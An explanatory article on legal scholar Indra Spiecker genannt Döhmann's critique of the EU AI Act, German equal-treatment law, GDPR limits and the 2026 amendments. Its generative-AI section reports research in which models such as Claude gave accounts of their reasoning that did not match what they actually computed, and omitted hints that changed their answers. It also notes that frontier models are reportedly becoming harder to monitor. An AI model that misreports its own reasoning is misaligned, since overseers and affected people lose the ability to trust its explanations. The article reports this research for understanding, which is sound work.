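# Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann on the EU AI Act

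## Who Spiecker is and how the AI Act works

Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann, usually shortened to Spiecker, is a German legal scholar who holds the Chair of Digitalization Law at the University of Cologne. She works on data protection and on how states regulate technology. She has written about the European Union's AI Act since 2021, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the first draft. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and in German the KI-Verordnung or KI-VO, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages.

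Spiecker supports a common European law but doubts that this one will work. In *Artificial lack of transparency*, an article for Cologne's university magazine, Voelkel reports that Spiecker is convinced a shared European approach is a very important step. In the same conversation, Spiecker called the Act's protections "hardly feasible in practice". She said the Act lacked effective monitoring and clear standards for content, and pointed out that individuals cannot check for themselves whether anyone complies.

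### Career and works

Spiecker came to AI from studying how public authorities decide when they do not know enough. That was the subject of her habilitation, the second thesis that German universities traditionally expect of future professors. She completed it at Osnabrück in 2007 while working at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Bonn. According to her official University of Cologne profile, *Prof. Dr. Indra Spiecker gen. Döhmann, LL.M. (Georgetown Univ.)*, she held a chair at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology from 2008 and one at Goethe University Frankfurt from 2013, and moved to Cologne in 2024. In Frankfurt she also directed the data protection research centre founded by the lawyer Spiros Simitis, and her Cologne institute places itself in that tradition.

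Much of her reputation comes from her work on the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which governs the processing of personal data and gives individuals rights over that data. She co-edited a German commentary on it in 2019 (1,474 pages, with Simitis and Gerrit Hornung) and an English one in 2023 (1,211 pages, with Hornung and two others). Such commentaries explain a law article by article, and German courts and practitioners rely on them heavily. Her own chapters include those on how national data protection authorities agree on a common position, which concern enforcement more than rights. In 2023 she co-founded a journal on AI law. She also advises governments, companies and NGOs, and represents clients before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

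Five texts contain most of her argument about AI and its regulation. The first three are listed in the University of Cologne's *Schriftenverzeichnis* (publication list), which runs to March 2024.

- 2021: an article in the law journal NVwZ on the Commission's draft, with A. Ebert. It concerns the draft only.
- 2022: a chapter on AI and data protection in a Cambridge handbook, under her name alone, from the period when the Act was still a draft.
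- 2023: a legal opinion with E. Towfigh on algorithmic discrimination and the Allgemeines Gleichbehandlungsgesetz (AGG), Germany's general equal treatment law. It too predates the final Act.
- 2024: a discussion paper on generative AI for the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, with the philosopher Judith Simon and the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg. It deals with the Act as adopted.
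- About 2025: the conversation with Voelkel, in which Spiecker speaks for herself. The article has no date, but it mentions the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and Germany's "last coalition government".

All five predate the amendments of July 2026, so her criticism in them concerns either the draft or the 2024 text. Some of it may now be stronger or weaker.

### Risk classes for systems, separate rules for models

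The AI Act regulates AI mainly according to how it is used. Pattern-recognition software that is subject to almost no duties in a photo album can be heavily regulated in a police station. Schöbel (2025), in *Die KI-VO und Compliance-Anforderungen für die deutsche Hochschullandschaft*, divides the law into four levels of rules for AI systems and rules for the models that many of these systems run on.

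The top tier consists of the practices prohibited by Article 5. One is social scoring, in which an operator scores people using data about their behaviour and then uses the score to decide, for example, who gets a loan or a kindergarten place. The original list also covered certain manipulative techniques, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work and in schools, with narrow exceptions.

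High-risk systems are the next tier below the bans, and the Act permits them only under strict requirements. Under Annex I, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent safety check before sale, as some medical devices do. Annex III adds systems for sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A provider can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk class by finding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider must document that assessment and register the system, but needs no prior approval.

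Article 50 adds transparency duties that apply regardless of risk class. People must be told that they are talking to a machine unless this is obvious. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them, and anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must disclose that it is one. For other AI systems, such as spam filters and most video games, the Act imposes almost no duties beyond a general one to help staff learn how AI works.

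The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which developers can build into many systems. The models behind ChatGPT are an example. Providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself through its AI Office.

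Maximum fines are graded in the same way. Latham & Watkins' *Ein bedeutender Schritt in der KI-Regulierung* (2025) lists them as 7 percent of annual turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices, 3 percent or €15 million for most other breaches, and 1 percent or €7.5 million at the lowest level.

### A system that sorts job applications

Suppose a software company sells a program that reads CVs, scores every applicant and passes the best fifty to the personnel department. The program falls in the high-risk class because Annex III covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The company can't use the exemption for harmless systems, because an Annex III system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, is always high-risk.

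The software company is the provider, because it develops the system and markets it under its own name. Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reprints, obliges it to make the system meet the Act's technical requirements. In practice the company has to

- run a risk-management process for as long as the product is on the market;
- check its training data for gaps and for bias that could lead to discrimination;
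- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- design the program so that a person can understand, correct and override its ranking;
- test accuracy, robustness and security, and give customers usable instructions.

The company then assesses whether it has met these requirements, signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. No outside body has to check the program first. Among the uses in Annex III, independent assessment currently applies only to biometric systems. After the sale, the company must monitor how the program performs and report serious incidents.

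The employer is the deployer. The Act's definition, quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, covers any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for private purposes. INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* summarises Article 26, under which an employer has to follow the provider's instructions, keep the logs for at least six months and warn the provider about risks. Under the wording in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, the people who oversee the system also need competence, training and authority, so a junior clerk who may not depart from the ranking would not qualify. An employer that controls the input data must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative.

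Before an employer uses a high-risk system at the workplace, it must also inform the affected workers and their representatives, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Another paragraph of the article covers outside applicants, who are not yet workers, because it requires the employer to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. An employer that puts its own name on the program or substantially modifies it also takes on the provider's duties.

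Most of these duties are owed to the authorities rather than to the applicant, because the Act is built as a product-safety law. Such a law sets requirements for a product, makes the manufacturer show that the product meets them, and has inspectors act against products that do not. Under the AI Act, the inspectors are the market surveillance authorities, national bodies that can order corrections or withdrawal. The person at risk benefits as a passenger benefits from rules on brakes, but has no claim of their own. The GDPR instead gives rights to the individual. An applicant can demand a copy of the data an employer holds on them, have errors corrected, complain to a data protection authority and sue for damages. Morgenthaler (2025), in *Pflichten für KI-Modelle*, draws the same contrast between protecting fundamental rights and regulating products, and Steege (2025), in *Nationale und europäische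 Regulierung von KI durch den AI Act*, notes that the AI Act gives affected citizens no claim to damages. The contrast is not absolute, since protecting fundamental rights is one of the Act's declared aims, anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, and the GDPR continues to apply alongside the Act.

### What applies in December 2026

Under the original timetable, the rules for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended that timetable. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Annex III rules to 2 December 2027 and the Annex I rules to 2 August 2028.

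| Date | Rules that start to apply | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans; AI literacy duty | In application, literacy duty since weakened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose AI models; rules on authorities and most penalties | In application |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most remaining provisions | In application |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August | In application, just begun |
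| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose AI models on the market before August 2025 | Still to come |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The European Union justified the delay by saying that technical standards, which turn the Act's broad requirements into something an engineer can test, were missing and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) supports this with fifteen interviews and a workshop, held with companies and civil society groups in autumn 2025. Participants complained of tight deadlines and of having nobody to ask for guidance. The sample is small and an industry association supported the study, but the civil society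 groups also wanted timely guidance and common standards, while warning against any dilution of the law. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

Besides moving dates, the Omnibus banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these bans by selling a system meant to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The Omnibus also moved machinery largely out of the Act and into its own sectoral law, which is to receive equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. It gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search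 engines.

The amendments loosened an obligation that was already in force. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. Now they need only take measures to support that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level of it. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is therefore not quite right to say that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force.

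Two of the changes matter for the program that sorts applications. More companies, including employers that use high-risk systems, may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Previously the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this, and the same safeguards now apply to employers.

The other change concerns programs already in use. If the software company lawfully sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The European Union specified in the Omnibus that the date of the first unit is decisive. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private employers have no such deadline. If the company updates its software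 every few weeks, the effect of this rule depends on which updates count as significant. Until the high-risk rules apply to the program, an applicant it rejects has to rely mainly on the GDPR and the AGG.

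## Risk classes and the rights of the people affected

Spiecker's published work on the AI Act begins with a 2021 article on the Commission's draft, written with A. Ebert for the journal NVwZ. Its title describes the EU as a trendsetter for AI regulation worldwide, but later writers also cite it for doubts about the draft, including that its definition of AI did not clearly separate AI from ordinary software. The final definition requires a system to have some autonomy and to infer its outputs from its inputs, and the recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. A filter that deducts five points for every gap in a CV therefore probably falls outside the AI Act. It can still discriminate, as a neural network can, and Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) covers both.

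The other doubt, about self-regulation, still applies. Under the draft, most providers of high-risk systems would check for themselves whether they met the requirements. Citing the 2021 article, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh (2023) write in *Automatisch benachteiligt* that self-regulation is "only ever as good as the shadow of the law behind it". They find it especially doubtful where the authority knows far less than the companies it supervises. The final Act kept the self-check for nearly all Annex III uses, including recruitment.

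Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency asked Spiecker and the lawyer Emanuel Towfigh whether the country's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) can cope with automated decisions. In their legal opinion, *Automatisch benachteiligt* ("automatically disadvantaged"), they concluded that it can do so only to a limited extent. The opinion dates from April 2023, so its criticism of the AI Act concerns the draft.

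### How a ranking program discriminates

The AGG prohibits disadvantaging people because of race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age or sexual identity, at work and in parts of private contract law. Discrimination is direct if the decision depends on the characteristic itself, as when a job advertisement addresses only men. It is indirect if a rule looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. An example would be requiring confident German for a job that does not need it.

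A program that scores people usually combines two algorithms. The first finds patterns in past cases, such as the careers of people a company has already hired, and turns them into rules. The second applies those rules to a new person, such as a job applicant. The score therefore reflects how similar people have fared on average, and it can be calculated without anyone knowing why the pattern exists. If a company has mostly hired men, the program can learn to prefer men, as happened with recruiting software that Amazon used for a time.

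Deleting the applicants' sex from the data does not solve the problem, because other data can stand in for it. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnic origin if many migrants live in one district. An unbroken employment record can be a proxy for sex, since women interrupt their careers more often for pregnancy and parental leave. Suppose the rejected applicant from the previous section is a woman who spent two years at home with a child. The program deducts points for the gap and ranks her 80th, and the personnel department sees only the first 50.

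How the employer can justify this depends on whether it is direct or indirect discrimination. The courts treat a proxy as direct discrimination if it is inseparable from the characteristic, as pregnancy is from sex. The employer can then usually justify it only by an essential and decisive requirement of the job. For indirect discrimination, a legitimate aim and proportionate means are enough. Using a career gap as a criterion is probably indirect discrimination, but it is often impossible to reconstruct which factor was decisive in a learning system's score.

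Some scholars therefore want a single new category based on the technical cause of the disadvantage. Spiecker and Towfigh reject this because victims would then need to understand even more of the technology, and it would be harder to keep the law up to date with technical change.

They also insist that a correlation by itself does not justify anything. Their invented example is a data set in which applicants who pay church tax are more productive. Productivity is useful to any employer, but Germany's Federal Labour Court asks whether somebody without the characteristic could do the job properly. Even if nobody without it could, the employer would have to show that the link was causal.

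### Why victims rarely notice and can rarely prove it

The woman in the example receives a polite rejection. She does not know that a program ranked her. Nor does she know what it counted or how it scored the other applicants, and the employer may not know that either if it bought the program from somebody else. A system that keeps learning may also have changed by the time anyone examines it.

Section 22 of the AGG eases the burden of proof, but less than it seems to. A claimant only has to present facts that suggest a link between her disadvantage and a protected characteristic, and the employer must then prove that there was no link. But she still has to prove in full that the employer treated her less favourably than somebody else. The usual clues, such as a discriminatory job advertisement, are rare when a program makes the selection.

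She also has little reason to try. Compensation tends to be low, legal advice costs money, and she has only two months to make her claim, typically from when she learns of the disadvantage. Spiecker and Towfigh call the likely result rational apathy, because giving up is sensible for each individual even if the total damage is large. Some discrimination has no identifiable victim, for example when a program never shows a job advertisement to women.

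These arguments explain convincingly how the problem arises, but they do not show how common it is. The opinion is a legal analysis with no data of its own on German employers, and several of its best-known cases, including Amazon's, come from abroad. But if victims rarely notice the problem, a small number of court cases does not show that it is rare.

### Where data protection law helps and where it stops

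Scoring a person nearly always involves personal data, so the GDPR applies. The opinion cites Spiecker's handbook chapter, *AI and Data Protection* (2022), on this point. The applicant can demand a copy of her data, which may include her score. Her right to have errors corrected does not help her, because the gap in her CV is real.

Article 22 of the GDPR goes further by giving people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. It has exceptions for contracts, consent and special laws, but in the first two cases the person can still demand that a human review the decision.

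Spiecker had argued earlier that this right achieves little. Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann (2019), in *Können Algorithmen diskriminieren?*, discuss a program of the Austrian employment service that sorted unemployed people into groups with good, middling and poor prospects, so that the service could concentrate its help on the middle group. The program gave all women a lower rating and lowered it further if they had children to look after, but did not mark men down for either reason. Article 22 hardly helped these women because a caseworker formally made the decision. Fröhlich and Spiecker feared that caseworkers would simply adopt the program's rating, and that each woman would then have to show that she was different from the average.

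The EU's Court of Justice has since closed part of this gap. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it. In February 2025 it ruled that people affected by such decisions can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure the company actually applied to their data. Both cases were about credit, but the job applicant's position is arguably stronger, since no human looks at any application ranked below fiftieth. The outcome is less certain if a personnel officer skims all the applications with the scores beside them.

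Even so, the GDPR regulates data processing, not the fairness of the result. A data protection authority can check whether the employer properly assessed the risk of discrimination and took suitable precautions. According to Spiecker and Towfigh, the authority has no power to investigate whether the software is biased or whether the employer discriminated against a particular person. The GDPR provides for damages, including for non-material harm, but the applicant must show that a breach of the GDPR caused the harm, and a discriminatory ranking may not involve a breach.

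The other limit is that the statistics that count against the applicant come from other people's careers, and she has no right to see those people's data. If the provider has truly anonymized the data, the GDPR does not apply to it. Fröhlich and Spiecker consider grouping people this way an injury in itself, even before anyone makes a decision. In their view, a program that attributes a group's features to a person constructs an image of her that she cannot influence, which interferes with her constitutional right to decide how she presents herself. They suggest that the law could ban statistical analysis by sex, and perhaps by its proxies, in especially sensitive areas. The EU already does something similar for insurance premiums.

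### What the final AI Act adds for the applicant

Spiecker and Towfigh found no rights for affected people in the draft AI Act. They also said it lacked the usual aids to enforcement, such as a reversed burden of proof, easier proof of causation and fixed-sum damages. They criticised the draft for naming the prevention of discrimination as an aim but containing hardly any rules specifically about it. The final Act addresses some of these criticisms.

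The right to an explanation in Article 86 is the most useful addition. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions in which a human takes part.

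If the employer admits that the career gap lowered the applicant's score, she can point out that women interrupt their careers more often than men, and a court may accept this as evidence of indirect discrimination. The explanation helps her much less if her score came from a hundred weak signals. The Act does not define the "main elements" of a decision, and an employer that bought the program may not know them. The next section discusses whether such explanations are true.

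Article 85 allows anyone to complain to the market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision on her case. Under the GDPR, by contrast, she can take the data protection authority to court if it does not deal with her complaint.

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe who is affected, what harm those people could suffer, how humans will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong, and report the result to the authority. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have to make this assessment.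 The applicant would benefit if she had applied to the city administration, but even then Article 27 would not give her a right to see the assessment.

The rules on data have become more specific too. Providers must look for bias that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take measures against it. Other lawyers had criticised the draft for not specifying which kinds of bias providers should avoid. Spiecker and Towfigh answered that leaving this open tends to help the people affected, because the rules then also cover new kinds of bias.

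Spiecker and Towfigh argued that the logs a high-risk system must keep could also serve as evidence of breaches of other laws, because the draft Act introduced the logs' purposes with the words "in particular". The final Article 12 lists three purposes and omits those words, which weakens this argument. In any case, the Act gives the applicant no access to the logs.

The criticism about proof and damages still applies, because the Act neither reverses the burden of proof nor creates a claim to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to prove damage caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

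Article 86 formally took effect in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the high-risk rules for recruitment software don't apply until December 2027. If the exception for systems already on sale by then covers the program, the employer can probably refuse an explanation even after that date.

For now, the applicant's best chance is to request her data and an explanation under the GDPR at once, and to use what she learns for a claim under the AGG before the two-month deadline. The employer has one month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex. The AGG gives her no right to information, but the Court of Justice decided in 2012 that a court may count an employer's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination. If she wins, she receives money but not the job. If the employer would have rejected her anyway, the compensation for non-material harm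 cannot exceed three months' salary.

### The case for regulating by risk

Much of what Spiecker and Towfigh found also supports the AI Act's approach. If victims rarely notice discrimination and seldom sue, a law that relies on their complaints won't reach most cases. Product rules apply before anyone applies for a job, and a provider that finds a bias in its training data protects everyone the program later ranks. Spiecker and Towfigh call for structural measures because nobody can expect to identify discrimination case by case.

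There is also a good reason for the Act not to define a fair result. Fairness has several mathematical definitions that often conflict. For instance, a program that selects equal shares of men and women may make more mistakes about one group than the other. Whether a particular disadvantage is justified depends on the job and the alternatives, which a court can examine better than legislators can when writing a general law on AI. On this view, the Act should make providers test and document their systems, and courts should decide under the AGG whether a disadvantage is justified.

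The legal scholar Ralf Poscher offers a more fundamental defence in the *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Data protection law traditionally treats every use of personal data as a matter of fundamental rights and requires transparency that AI systems do not offer. Poscher would give up the idea of an independent right to data protection and instead have the law assess how a system behaves, what risks it creates and which other rights, such as liberty or equality, it affects.

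Fröhlich and Spiecker argue nearly the opposite, since for them the sorting is already an injury. The difference matters most for people whom a program profiles without any visible consequence, and less for the applicant, who has lost a chance of a job and whose right to equal treatment is at stake on either view. Poscher's approach still depends on somebody being able to enforce that right, and enforcement is where the AI Act gives the applicant the least help.

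### The proposals and the AGG reform of 2026

Spiecker and Towfigh propose to strengthen both the individual and the institutions that could act for her. For individuals, they recommend the following changes to the AGG or its interpretation:

- To reverse the burden of proof, a claimant should only have to show that the other side used an automated decision system.
- "Relationships" should become a protected characteristic, to cover people who suffer a disadvantage because of a statistical link to others. A US program for predicting reoffending, for example, took account of crime and drug use among a person's family, friends and neighbours.
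- The definition of indirect discrimination should mention automated systems expressly.
- The law should cover consumer contracts whose terms depend on scoring or profiling.
- Developers and service providers should be liable as well as users.
- When a court weighs whether indirect discrimination is justified, it should consider how prone the system is to discriminate, and the user should have to prove that it is not.

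The institutional proposals are these:

- Recognised associations and the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency should be able to sue without an individual victim.
- Associations should also be able to enforce a victim's rights in their own name.
- The agency should run a conciliation service, and users of automated systems should have to take part if the affected person requests it.
- The agency should have a right to information about algorithms and their training and test data, with protection for trade secrets.
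- A public authority, preferably the agency, should supervise automated systems for discrimination, with access to data and source code where necessary. The agency should also have investigative powers under the AI Act.
- Certification by state-accredited bodies should take precedence over self-assessment, and the state should have a say in technical standards.

The change to the burden of proof would help the applicant most. Its weakness is that an employer who rejects women on gut feeling would be better off in court than one who uses a carefully tested program. Spiecker and Towfigh reply that automated systems carry their own risks, and that the employer chose the system and can choose one it understands. They also discuss a milder version, in which independent certification would initially satisfy the employer's burden, but warn that this would bring its own risks.

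The new characteristic is harder to defend. The agency's English fact sheet, *The General Equal Treatment Act and the protection against discrimination* (2023), states that the AGG does not cover discrimination based on correlations. The claim in the opinion is narrower. Correlations with sex or origin can already count as indirect discrimination, and the gap concerns links unrelated to any protected characteristic. But every statistical prediction relies on links of some kind, so almost any score could require a justification unless the legislator defined "relationships" narrowly.

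Lawyers also disagree about whether a state agency should have the right to sue. Critics object that the agency would take sides in a private dispute and upset the balance between the parties. Spiecker and Towfigh concede that this would be a big step, but consider it justified because the parties are already unequal. They would let only associations enforce an individual victim's rights, because of the same objection. It is not obvious why the objection should weigh less when the agency sues without a victim. Spiecker and Towfigh go further on suits by associations, arguing that EU law requires that associations be allowed to sue. The prevailing view among German lawyers is that the existing right to assist a claimant in court is formally enough.

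On 13 April 2026, two German ministries presented a draft reform of the AGG that includes one of these proposals, the conciliation service at the agency. The draft would also let the agency assist claimants in court or submit a statement if the court asks for one, but these powers are much weaker than a right to sue. In its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes (AGG)* (2026), the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte attributes most of the draft to minimum requirements in EU directives. The conciliation service is therefore weak evidence that the opinion persuaded anyone in government.

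The draft contained no rules on automated decisions, no right of action for associations and no new protected characteristics. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte called for all three and cited the opinion in support of disclosure duties for those who make, sell and use software for automated decisions. The organisation went too far in claiming that the AGG currently offers no way to act against algorithmic discrimination. Spiecker and Towfigh argue that the law already covers such cases in principle and fails mainly in enforcement.

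The draft would also extend the deadline for claims from two months to four, so the applicant could wait for the employer's answer under the GDPR even if the employer takes the full three months. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte considers four months far too short and wants three years, or at least twelve months.

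## Generative AI: hidden values, unreliable explanations and unclear responsibility

An applicant who obtains an explanation under the AI Act still has to trust it. In *Generative AI*, Simon, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and von Luxburg (2024) doubt that anyone can currently guarantee that such an explanation is true. Their discussion paper for the Leopoldina came out in German on 17 October 2024 (Leopoldina, *Discussion Paper on the responsible development and use of generative AI*), and an English translation followed.

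The paper describes seven problem areas: bias, explainable AI, deception, power, AI as critical infrastructure, responsibility and openness. It concludes that the AI Act and other laws, such as the GDPR and copyright law, address many of the risks insufficiently or not at all, but it does not support this with an article-by-article analysis of the Act. The paper is a joint work in a series whose authors need not agree on every point, so a given statement in it is not necessarily Spiecker's own view.

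### Choices about bias, and errors that spread

A generative model learns from texts and images that people have produced and, unless somebody intervenes, repeats the values in them. Simon and colleagues give the example of an AI system with data from 1950, which in 2024 would still decide by the standards of 1950.

Intervening also involves a value judgement. In early 2024, Google's AI assistant Gemini depicted the founding fathers of the United States with different skin colours and genders, although they were all white men. The same variety might suit an advertisement. Somebody therefore has to decide, for each kind of use, whether a model should show society as it is or counteract its inequalities, and this decision cannot be made mathematically. Simon and colleagues conclude that developers should not decide alone and that groups at risk of discrimination should take part.

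The argument is sound up to this last step, which leaves unclear who would organise the discussion and what happens if the groups disagree. A company that releases several models a year could hardly hold a public debate about each one, but it could publish the choices it made so that others can object.

Bias also matters more when many products run on the same model. Suppose three banks use unrelated programs, each of which wrongly rejects 10 percent of good customers. If the errors are independent, all three banks will reject only one good customer in a thousand. If the programs run on the same model and make the same errors, all three will reject one in ten. Simon and colleagues call this a risk of "algorithmic monoculture", and add that nobody notices the shared cause because customers cannot see the underlying model. They do not discuss an advantage of sharing a model, which is that correcting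 it once can correct every product built on it.

### Why the explanation for a refused loan can mislead

In the paper's main example, a bank's AI system rejects Mr Schmidt's loan application and a second program supplies the reason: he is too old and his income is too low. According to Simon and colleagues, a complex neural network has no single true reason for its decision. The second program looks for a plausible one afterwards.

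One common method of explaining a decision is to change the applicant's data and see when the answer changes. Suppose a bank rejects loan applicants who are over 60 and earn less than €3,000 a month. Mr Schmidt is 63 and earns €2,800. He would get the loan if he earned €200 more or if he were three years younger, so the bank can correctly give either his income or his age as the reason. With a neural network that has hundreds of interacting factors, the bank has far more explanations to choose from, and different methods often produce completely different ones.

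A bank could also cheat by combining a discriminatory system with an explanation program that always gives unobjectionable reasons. Simon and colleagues, citing 2022 research by von Luxburg and others, maintain that even extensive external tests cannot expose this. In the German original, *Generative KI* (2024), the sentence is about manipulated explanations, but the English translation uses "decision" instead, which blurs the point.

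The claim is somewhat too broad. Anyone who can query the bank's system freely can change only the postcode and see whether the result changes. If it does, an explanation that denied the postcode's influence was false. The test cannot show that an explanation is complete, however, and Mr Schmidt cannot run it because he sees only his own rejection.

Language models are harder to explain because each word depends on the user's prompt and on everything the model has written so far. In 2024 Simon and colleagues wrote that no technology could trace these connections and that it was hard to imagine one. Researchers have since traced some of them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the model formed an internal representation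 of Texas before answering Austin. When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered Sacramento, which showed that the representation helped cause the answer. But the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Simon and colleagues were more convincing when they warned against the obvious shortcut of asking the model for its reasons. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the approximate sum and one for the last digit. When they asked Claude how it had done this, it instead described the school method of carrying the one.

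*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints to the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

Self-reports are sometimes informative, though. In another 2025 experiment, Lindsey planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, named the concept about 20 percent of the time. This counts against the paper's claim that language models have no understanding of their own functioning, but a court could not rely on such self-reports.

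All three studies concern models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may not be easier to check. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked AI companies about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Simon and colleagues would accept opaque systems for routine tasks where mistakes are harmless or easy to spot, such as drafting an email. Where an explanation is essential, they recommend simpler models that people can read directly, such as decision trees, even if the results are worse. That is good advice for Mr Schmidt's bank. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models often predict about as well as opaque ones on structured data, and credit records are structured data.

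A decision tree cannot summarise a long case file for a judge. Simon and colleagues ask who would check an AI-generated summary, and whether checking it would use up the time saved. The time needed depends on the error. Comparing a statement with the page it refers to is quick, but somebody has to read the file to find an important passage that the summary left out.

### Deception, power and responsibility

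Simon and colleagues distinguish four ways in which generative AI can deceive people:

- Users may not realise that they are talking to a machine, which matters most in sensitive settings such as psychotherapy.
- They may know it is a machine but credit it with empathy or consciousness, as users already did with the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s.
- The output itself may be fake, such as a cloned voice that asks relatives for money.
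- A search engine or PDF reader may mix existing information with newly generated text, so that users cannot tell which is which.

Companies and authorities gain a problematic power over people because they learn more about them than those people know. Someone who doesn't know what a program infers from her behaviour cannot protect herself against it. Copyright holders are in a similar position because developers often train models on their works without informing or paying them.

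Responsibility becomes unclear because one company trains the model, another builds it into a product and a third uses the product. Human control also varies. A person can use AI as an aid, intervene only in exceptional cases, or have no way to change the result. Simon and colleagues add that it is technically impossible to reproduce an AI decision in order to check it.

This last premise was too strong. Language models usually choose words with some randomness. Operators can switch this off, but the answers may still vary. In 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. After it changed how the computer grouped its calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical. A provider that stores the input, the settings and the exact version of the model can therefore repeat a decision, which shows what the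 system did but not why.

Simon and colleagues see arguments for and against open models. Outsiders can examine them more easily, and nobody can suddenly withdraw them. In May 2024 the Google subsidiary DeepMind released its protein-research tool AlphaFold 3 with restricted access and without the code, which it released for non-commercial use that November. But anyone can also adapt an open model to produce hate comments or fake news. Simon and colleagues think the present combination of easy, seemingly free access and opaque commercial systems is probably the worst.

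### What the AI Act covers

The assessments in the following table refer to the Act as amended in July 2026. They do not come from Simon and colleagues, whose paper contains no such comparison.

| Problem area | Main rules | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | Data rules for high-risk systems; documentation of models | Partly covered. Providers must look for bias, but affected groups have no say. |
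| Explanations | Right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions | Largely missing. No rule requires proof that an explanation is faithful. |
| Deception | Article 50 | Covered for chatbots, partly for fakes, hardly for false beliefs about what AI can do. |
| Power | Copyright policy; summary of training data | Partly covered. Copyright holders get information but no payment. |
| AI as infrastructure | Articles 51 to 55 | Partly covered. Models must meet standards, but nothing limits dependence on them. |
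| Responsibility | Article 25 | Partly covered for high-risk systems, largely missing for others. |
| Openness | Lighter duties for open models | Partly covered. Nobody has a right to lasting access. |

**Labelling.** Article 50 has the most direct effect on ordinary users. The notice it requires for chatbot users works well against mistaking a chatbot for a person. It does much less to stop people from believing that a chatbot has feelings, since people believed this of ELIZA although they knew it was a program.

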